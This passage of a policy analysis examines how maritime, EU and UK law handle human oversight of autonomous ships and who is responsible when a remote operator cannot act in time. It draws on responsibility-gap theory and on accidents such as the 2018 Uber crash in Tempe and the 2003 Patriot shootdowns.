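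None of this requires the operator to act at the moment of failure, because the machine reaches the fallback state itself and people restore normal operation later. The code recommends that the ship notify its operators when it enters a fallback state, but a ship that has lost its link may be unable to. The control room therefore needs its own alarm for when it loses contact with the ship. Paragraph 18.2.4 supports this by recommending that operators know the status of the connection.

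The harbour approach in the owner's plan has no lasting fallback state, so it may not meet these provisions unless a tug is already attached. Paragraph 8.5 calls for contingency plans when a ship can no longer stay in a fallback state, but in a narrow channel, help would arrive too late if the ship had to send for it.

### The human element in the risk assessment

Chapter 7 of the code sets out what the risk assessment should cover. Paragraph 7.8 lists hazards such as loss of function, cyber incidents, software failure, fire and electric shock. It does not list human error, fatigue or a late response from the operator. An assessor could include these under the "systemic" hazards the paragraph also mentions, but an owner could produce a long assessment without considering them.

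Other provisions address human limits. Annex 1, paragraph 2.4, recommends a summary of which tasks people and machines perform, with enough detail to evaluate the operators' workload. Paragraph 14.2.1.8 makes fatigue a factor in staffing decisions, and paragraph 11.2.3 makes stress a factor in safety management. The danger is that one department records that operators will be tired and overloaded, while another calculates the ship's accident risk without taking this into account.

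Under paragraph 7.9, the measures that reduce risk should consist mainly of independent layers, and an operator whose only alarm comes from the faulty software is not independent of it. Under paragraph 7.10, the owner should verify that the measures in the assessment work, so an owner who counts the operator as one of those measures has to test the operator too. A regulator should also ask about accidents that operators might cause by taking over needlessly, since the code does not mention them specifically.

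### A ship "in the charge of a master"

The code supplements older treaties and cannot override them. Its preamble states that autonomous ships must conform to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982. Article 94 of that convention requires each flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships. The flag state must also ensure that every ship is "in the charge of a master and officers" with appropriate qualifications, and that the crew's size and qualifications suit the ship.

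On a strict reading, these words require people on board. The governments that negotiated the convention knew only ships with crews, and a rule about the number of crew seems to imply that there is a crew. In the 2024 joint group, one delegation made a similar argument about the IMO's safety management code. It said the code's description of the master's overriding authority implied that the master had to be on board.

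Article 94 can be read more flexibly because it does not say where the master and crew must be. It ties the size of the crew to the ship's type, machinery and equipment, so on this reading the number needed on board can fall as equipment improves, perhaps to zero. The article also directs flag states to follow generally accepted international regulations, so the IMO's work has some influence on how it is interpreted. The joint group had already agreed that a master might not need to be on board, depending on the technology and on whether other people were aboard.

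The flexible reading is more persuasive for a ship with qualified people in charge ashore. It does not help an owner who wants no master, because Article 94 requires one on either reading. Even if the owner of the example ship concluded that an operator adds nothing to collision avoidance, they would still have to appoint someone to command the ship. That person must be named, qualified and have real authority, but the duty does not by itself require them to react within seconds.

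A control room in another country raises a separate problem because, as one delegation in the joint group pointed out, such a room, unlike a ship, is not an extension of the flag state's territory. If the example ship's flag state wanted to inspect a control room abroad or question an operator there, it might need the host country's cooperation. The IMO's legal committee has said that the two states would need to make suitable arrangements. A regulator should see those arrangements before approving the ship, since the flag state would find it hard to keep effective control through a master it cannot reach.

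### Whether cameras can keep a lookout

Rule 5 of the 1972 international collision regulations comes much closer to requiring action in real time. Every vessel must at all times keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the circumstances, so that the situation and the risk of collision can be fully appraised. The code leaves this duty in place, since paragraph 16.2 requires compliance with the collision regulations and paragraph 8.1.1 gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

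There are at least three ways to apply the rule to the example ship:

- **A person on board.** Sight and hearing are human senses, and the phrase "as well as" makes radar and other equipment an addition to them. On this reading, an uncrewed ship cannot comply.
- **A person ashore.** Cameras and microphones carry sight and sound to the control room, where a person makes the appraisal. The rule does not specify how far the eyes may be from the bridge.
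- **Software alone.** The rule places the duty on the vessel and is concerned with the result. If sensors and software detect and assess other vessels as well as a good lookout does, no person needs to watch.

The first reading stays close to the rule's wording but does not fit its purpose very well, because having people on board does not guarantee a proper lookout, as the collision between Daroja and Erin Wood showed. The third reading stretches the text furthest, because its supporters have to show that a machine can see, hear and make a full appraisal. The second is a reasonable middle position, provided the picture and sound are good enough and someone is paying attention to them.

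That condition is a problem for the example ship. When its operator turns to another ship's screen, nobody is looking or listening for it, and the words "at all times" do not obviously allow a gap. For those minutes, the owner has to rely on the third reading, even if the permit describes a remote lookout. A regulator who accepts only the second reading would require a dedicated watcher for each ship, or at least for each one in busy water.

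The STCW rules make this stricter for conventional ships. A lookout must be able to give the task full attention, without other duties that interfere. The officer in charge of the watch must be on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as a chartroom. Paragraph 14.1.3 of the MASS Code allows a flag state to treat a control room ashore as such a place. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of control rooms to decide this, but the IMO working group kept the paragraph. The paragraph covers only where the officer may be, so an officer who handles three ships and the port paperwork still has the problem of other duties.

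An owner could strengthen the case for remote lookout by running a trial in which the control room and an experienced lookout on the bridge watch the same water. The trial would compare how early each notices small boats, lights and fog signals, by day and night. A good result would not bind a court after a collision, and courts in different countries might interpret Rule 5 differently. But it would show whether the dispute is only about the rule's wording or also about safety.

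### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has its own provision on human oversight, Article 14. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation
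- remain aware that they may trust its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override it
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Monitoring and intervention can require action in real time, but Article 14 sets no response time. It requires oversight measures to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Its reference to a safe state is important for ships, because a stop button that left the example ship drifting towards rocks would hardly meet the article's purpose.

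The EU has postponed these duties. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products.

For most commercial ships, however, Article 14 does not apply directly to the navigation software. The directive on marine equipment is listed in Section B of Annex I, with the laws on aircraft, trains and cars. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 is not among them. Instead, Article 105 amends the marine equipment directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it sets technical standards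 for AI safety components. Human oversight requirements could therefore apply to ships through those standards, on a separate timetable.

Even this route may miss some software. The marine equipment directive covers equipment that international conventions require flag states to approve, and a new kind of navigation system may not yet be in that category. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III does not cover such a system either, because its entry on infrastructure includes road traffic but not shipping. The directive on recreational craft, by contrast, is in Section A of Annex I, where Article 14 applies in full to high-risk systems, so the Act could regulate the AI on a yacht more directly than the AI on a container ship.

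The Act may also apply to software used in the control room. Annex III includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks according to their individual behaviour. If the owner of the example ship used such software to assign ships to operators according to how alert it judged them to be, Article 14 could require human oversight of that software from December 2027, whatever rules applied to the software steering the ship.

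## Deciding who is responsible when the operator could not have acted

The law can require the example ship to have a master ashore without requiring that person to react within seconds. Suppose the ship's software mistakes a drifting boat for a patch of waves and raises no alarm. The ship runs the boat down and kills a fisherman while the operator, who is also the master, is rightly attending to another ship. The operator is named on the permit but could not have acted in time.

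### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, so holding them responsible for it like an ordinary tool can be unfair. He called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmer may have warned everyone that the weapon was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

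A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and blame seems due, but nobody had enough control to deserve it. If the owner of the example ship tested the software thoroughly and the regulator knowingly accepted a small remaining risk, there may be no gap, because the collision may be an accident for which nobody deserves blame. The family should still receive compensation. There is also no gap if the designer knew that the cameras missed low boats and kept quiet, because the designer deserves blame. An investigator therefore has to examine the decisions made before the voyage before concluding that nobody is responsible.

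### The argument that some vessels rule out human control

Meaningful human control is control of a kind that makes people properly responsible for what a system does. Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the term into use, and its exact conditions are still disputed. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, argue that some vessels cannot have it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

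1. A person is responsible for a machine's decision only if they are closely involved in it and have the expertise to judge it.
2. Owners choose highly autonomous vessels for their speed and independence, which close human involvement would take away.
3. Poor communications at sea, and above all under water, can make close involvement impossible anyway.
4. Some vessels therefore cannot be under meaningful human control.
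5. Nobody has found another way to close responsibility gaps, so the gaps will remain on those vessels.

Adding a person to approve each decision does not solve the problem. Albrecht and colleagues compare a hurried or unqualified operator to someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Even an expert may give the machine's advice too much weight. If the operator takes the time to judge each decision properly, the vessel loses the speed that justified the automation.

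The point about communications is strong under water. Water absorbs radio waves, cables limit a vehicle's range, and sound travels at only about 1,500 metres a second. A message to a vehicle 15 kilometres away and its reply would take 20 seconds, plus any time spent thinking. The point is weaker for the example ship, because radio delays near a coast are usually short and the operator's attention limits the response more than the radio link does.

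Albrecht and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that meaningful human control stops being useful wherever removing people is an advantage in itself. Taking the crew off a dangerous deck is an advantage, but the ship can still have an operator ashore. Human control conflicts with removing people only when involving the operator would undo the benefit, such as when the software has to avoid a boat within seconds.

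They would rule out high autonomy where society cannot give up responsibility, which they think may be true of weapons. People would make the decisions there, with AI supporting them or handling less sensitive tasks. Elsewhere, they would accept a highly autonomous vessel if its owner could clearly show that it was safe enough. This division is sensible, but they give no test for deciding which category a vessel belongs in. A container ship could probably be allowed high autonomy, but an uncrewed passenger ferry is harder to classify.

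Ole Andreas Alsos, a co-editor of *Safety by Design*, is more optimistic. He told The Maritime Executive that the book shows how to create systems in which people keep meaningful control. Better design can help an operator ashore, but it cannot shorten the time sound takes to travel through water. A more basic question is whether responsibility requires close involvement in each decision.

### Control that does not require a last-minute rescue

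Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that it does not. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and set two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and to the facts that bear on them. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed to do this. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. Similarly, the example ship's software might seem to recognise fishing boats when it is only detecting their lights. It would then miss an unlit boat, although the reason for avoiding the boat, the people in it, had not changed.

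An owner can improve tracking by changing the software or by simplifying the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The owner of the example ship could keep it out of fishing grounds.

Tracing means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one designer or user who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of a crash is still responsible because they chose earlier to drink. With an autonomous system, someone other than the operator, such as a designer or manager, may have made the earlier choice.

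The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap even though everyone means well. The example ship could easily have the same gap if its designer knew about the unlit boats and its owner did not.

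For the ship, the two conditions would require work from several people before it sails:

- **The owner** would appoint a manager who knows from test results which boats the sensors miss, decides where the ship may go, and accepts responsibility for that decision. The manager would need the power to keep the ship in port.
- **The designer** would test whether the software responds to the right features of a boat, and explain its known failures in terms that the manager and operator can understand.
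- **The operator** would check at the start of a shift that the day's conditions suit the software and that the controls work, and report anything that makes the job impossible.

The operator's duty resembles one that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe for pilots, who should check that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. Pilots rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this checking, and if a reasonable check by the pilot would not have revealed a fault, they may be responsible instead. None of these duties requires the operator to save the drifting boat in two and a half minutes.

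This account also answers part of Matthias's argument. Someone who settles an important matter by a coin toss cannot blame the coin, even though nobody could predict how it would land. Similarly, an owner who knows that the software makes occasional errors can be responsible for sending the ship where such errors kill people. The answer is less convincing when nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of error.

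Albrecht and colleagues would reject this as too weak. They think that a person who decides only when and how to use a system lacks meaningful control because that person cannot control the system's individual decisions. But their view has trouble explaining why a drunk driver who cannot control the car is still plainly responsible. In at least some cases, then, earlier choices can be enough to make a person responsible without close involvement.

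The alternative also has weaknesses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, but they don't show that the two are sufficient or say how reliably a system must respond. They also accept that a system under such control can do terrible things, for example when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. A regulator who is satisfied that someone is responsible for the example ship still has to ask whether the ship is safe.

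### When the nearest person takes the blame

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but there is also the opposite danger that people blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator instead protects the reputation of a technology that the operator had little control over.

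One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. Misleading instrument readings made operators think there was too much water in the system, so they shut off emergency pumps while the reactor was losing water. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with a filter. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their mistakes separately from the conditions that produced them.

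Safety standards can contribute to operators being blamed for failures they could not prevent. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, while US rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. If that time is too short for a pilot to respond, the autopilot has still met its standard and only the pilot appears to have failed. A standard that gave ship operators three minutes' notice would have the same effect if many of them needed five.

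The person nearest to an accident does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Investigators are less likely to have that much time after an accident at sea, because a sinking is reported the same day.

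Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and mostly American press coverage, which show how blame can shift but not how often it does. Shipping does seem vulnerable to this, though. In Ocean Oculus' *Autonomous vessel accountability*, Ross Macfarlane of MASSPeople says that responsibility under present maritime law "always comes back to the master". That may be fair to a master who could have refused to sail, but it is much less fair to an operator who holds the title for an eight-hour shift and takes over a route that somebody else chose.

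### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

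| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looked down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second, without alerting the driver |
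| About 1 | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it would slow only gradually and leave the driver to handle the emergency.

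The driver could have acted, although not on the alarm, which came only 0.2 seconds before impact. Her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet computer just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

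Uber's decisions had nevertheless left her as almost the only protection. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly to prevent interference between radars. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that Uber had given up a valuable safeguard.

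About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones. Uber therefore had evidence that drivers were not always watching the road, but it still relied on one driver per car.

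NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB determines causes but does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

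Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. A county prosecutor had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber.

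The outcome partly fits Elish's description, because only the person nearest to the accident was convicted of a crime. But the driver could control whether she watched a show, so she was not merely a scapegoat, although her fault does not excuse Uber's. A prosecutor can prove a simple breach of duty more easily than a crime spread across many company decisions. That may explain the result, but it does not make the result a fair measure of everyone's responsibility.

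The case would be much closer to the example ship if the driver had been recording an event on the tablet, as her job sometimes required. She might then have missed Herzberg while doing assigned work, and most of the responsibility would have belonged to the people who gave one person both tasks. The ship's operator is also doing assigned work when dealing with another ship.

Conversely, an operator might be watching a film when the software fails to detect a boat until it is too late for even an attentive person to prevent a fatal collision. The owner could reasonably dismiss the operator for neglecting the job, but the neglect did not cause the death. Investigators therefore need to establish separately whether the operator was careful and whether a careful operator could have prevented the accident.

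### Control exercised in advance

Armed forces have long used weapons that may have to fire before a person can approve each shot. Crews can set some air-defence systems to fire automatically, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. The crew then controls the system mainly by deciding when and where to use automatic fire, and against what kinds of target.

In defence of this approach, the legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep enough control over autonomous weapons by following proper targeting procedures before an attack, even if nobody takes part in the final decision to fire. In response, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised from a distance and in advance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to understand the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war, its resistance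 to tampering and whether anyone could switch it off in time, and being formally responsible does not provide that knowledge.

The American Patriot air-defence system shows how such control can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, summarised in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer an electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery was working without its normal links to headquarters because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

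People therefore made the final decision to fire on the Tornado, but earlier decisions had left them badly prepared. The inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and that training had not focused on spotting false alarms. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system was tracking whether an object's flight path resembled a missile's, when what mattered was whether the object was hostile.

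The Navy aircraft is a closer example of automatic fire. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, not realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire by itself.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that Patriot ran largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust its software. The task force thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights and few enemy missiles. It recommended more operator involvement, along with changes to software, displays and training. The Tornado case shows why those other changes matter, because the Patriot crew were already involved but had poor information.

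The example ship's owner could make the same mistake with a setting that is reasonable in winter but dangerous on the first day of a summer regatta. Control in advance requires someone to notice that conditions have changed and withdraw the software's permission to act alone. The owner should name that person, make sure they hear about the regatta, and give them enough time and authority to stop the ship. If their ignoring the news led to a collision, responsibility would be easy to trace, even though nobody could have stopped the ship in the last minute before impact.

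### Making the company pay

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, points out that the IMO's new code determines neither civil nor criminal liability after an accident. National law and older treaties govern these questions. Zacharia expects responsibility for accidents involving autonomous ships to be complex, because shipowners share it with other parties.

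That complexity could leave a victim's family without compensation. Under the 1910 international convention on collisions, a ship at fault is liable for the damage. If a collision is accidental, or its cause remains in doubt, those who suffered the losses bear them. So a family might have to prove that somebody was at fault for a software error that even the software's designers struggle to explain.

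The simplest remedy is strict liability, which means the owner pays even if nobody proves the owner was at fault. International law already applies it, with some exceptions, to oil pollution from tankers. The family would claim from the owner, who could then try to recover the money from the software company. This is fairer than making an operator pay, and it gives the owner a reason to prevent accidents.

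The incentive weakens if the law caps the payment, as it often does for shipowners. Suppose the example ship has a 1% chance each year of a collision that does £20 million of harm, and another radar would halve that chance for £60,000 a year. The radar would prevent an average of £100,000 of harm a year, so an owner who had to pay for all the harm would save money by fitting it. With a cap of £10 million, the radar would reduce the owner's average payments by only £50,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the owner might leave it out.

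Payment also does not settle who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that liability to pay may require only a simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Strict liability can therefore compensate the fisherman's family without closing any responsibility gap. If a manager had hidden test results, the company's payment would be a poor substitute for holding that manager to account.

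### The UK's division of responsibility for cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between companies and users more precisely. It applies to road vehicles in Great Britain, and the government has planned to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a company cannot call a car self-driving if it relies on someone to watch the road.

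Each authorised car has an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives while the system is engaged, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

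The car can ask the user-in-charge to take over, and the user's immunity ends when the transition period runs out. That period has to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The user has a legal duty to respond, but the car has to deal safely with a user who does not, so a slow response should not by itself cause a crash.

The Act also creates offences for companies that withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. Senior managers can be liable too. An earlier Act, from 2018, makes the insurer compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

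The immunity would not have protected the Tempe driver, whose job was to monitor the road and intervene. But the Act would have made it clear that a car like Uber's was not legally self-driving. A similar rule for ships would make the owner of the example ship choose between relying on the operator and relying on the software to avoid small boats. If the safety case relied on the operator to watch for them, the owner would have to provide an operator with enough time and attention to do it. If the software had to avoid boats alone, the company, not the operator, would be responsible for the software's failures.

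The Act would need changes before it could work at sea. It relies on one national regulator, but a ship may be registered in one country, controlled from another and run on software from a company in a third. A ship's master also commands the whole voyage, so complete immunity would be too generous if the master had ignored a storm warning. It would make more sense to protect the master from blame for what the software does, but not for the master's own decisions about when and where to sail.

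### Duties that a person can fulfil

Whatever liability system a country chooses, the operator needs a fair list of duties. The owner of the example ship could write one that separates what the operator can do from what others must do.

| Event | What the operator answers for | What others answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a boat without raising an alarm | Nothing, if the operator was doing assigned work | The designer, for known faults; the owner, for the choice of route |
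| An alarm leaves less time than a competent operator needs | Making a reasonable attempt | The owner and designer, for relying on a rescue |
| An alarm leaves ample time and the operator ignores it | Failing to respond | The owner, if earlier lapses went unchecked |
| Two ships need help at once | Calling a colleague and choosing sensibly between the ships | The owner, for staffing |
| The operator reports being too tired to work | An honest report | The manager, for acting on it |

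Some duties look strict but are impossible to fulfil. An owner might require the operator to "remain vigilant at all times", but research on monitoring gives little reason to think anyone can do this through a quiet eight-hour shift. After an accident, the owner could almost always point to a lapse. A regulator should ask for duties that investigators can check, such as staying at the desk, keeping alarms switched on and handing over a ship when another needs full attention.

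The owner could test the list of duties by giving a group of qualified operators the same emergency in a simulator. If nine out of ten fulfil a duty and the tenth ignores the alarm to look at a phone, it is reasonable to hold that operator responsible. If seven out of ten try properly and fail, the fault lies in the duty, and an owner who keeps it in the safety case should be held responsible for the next failure.
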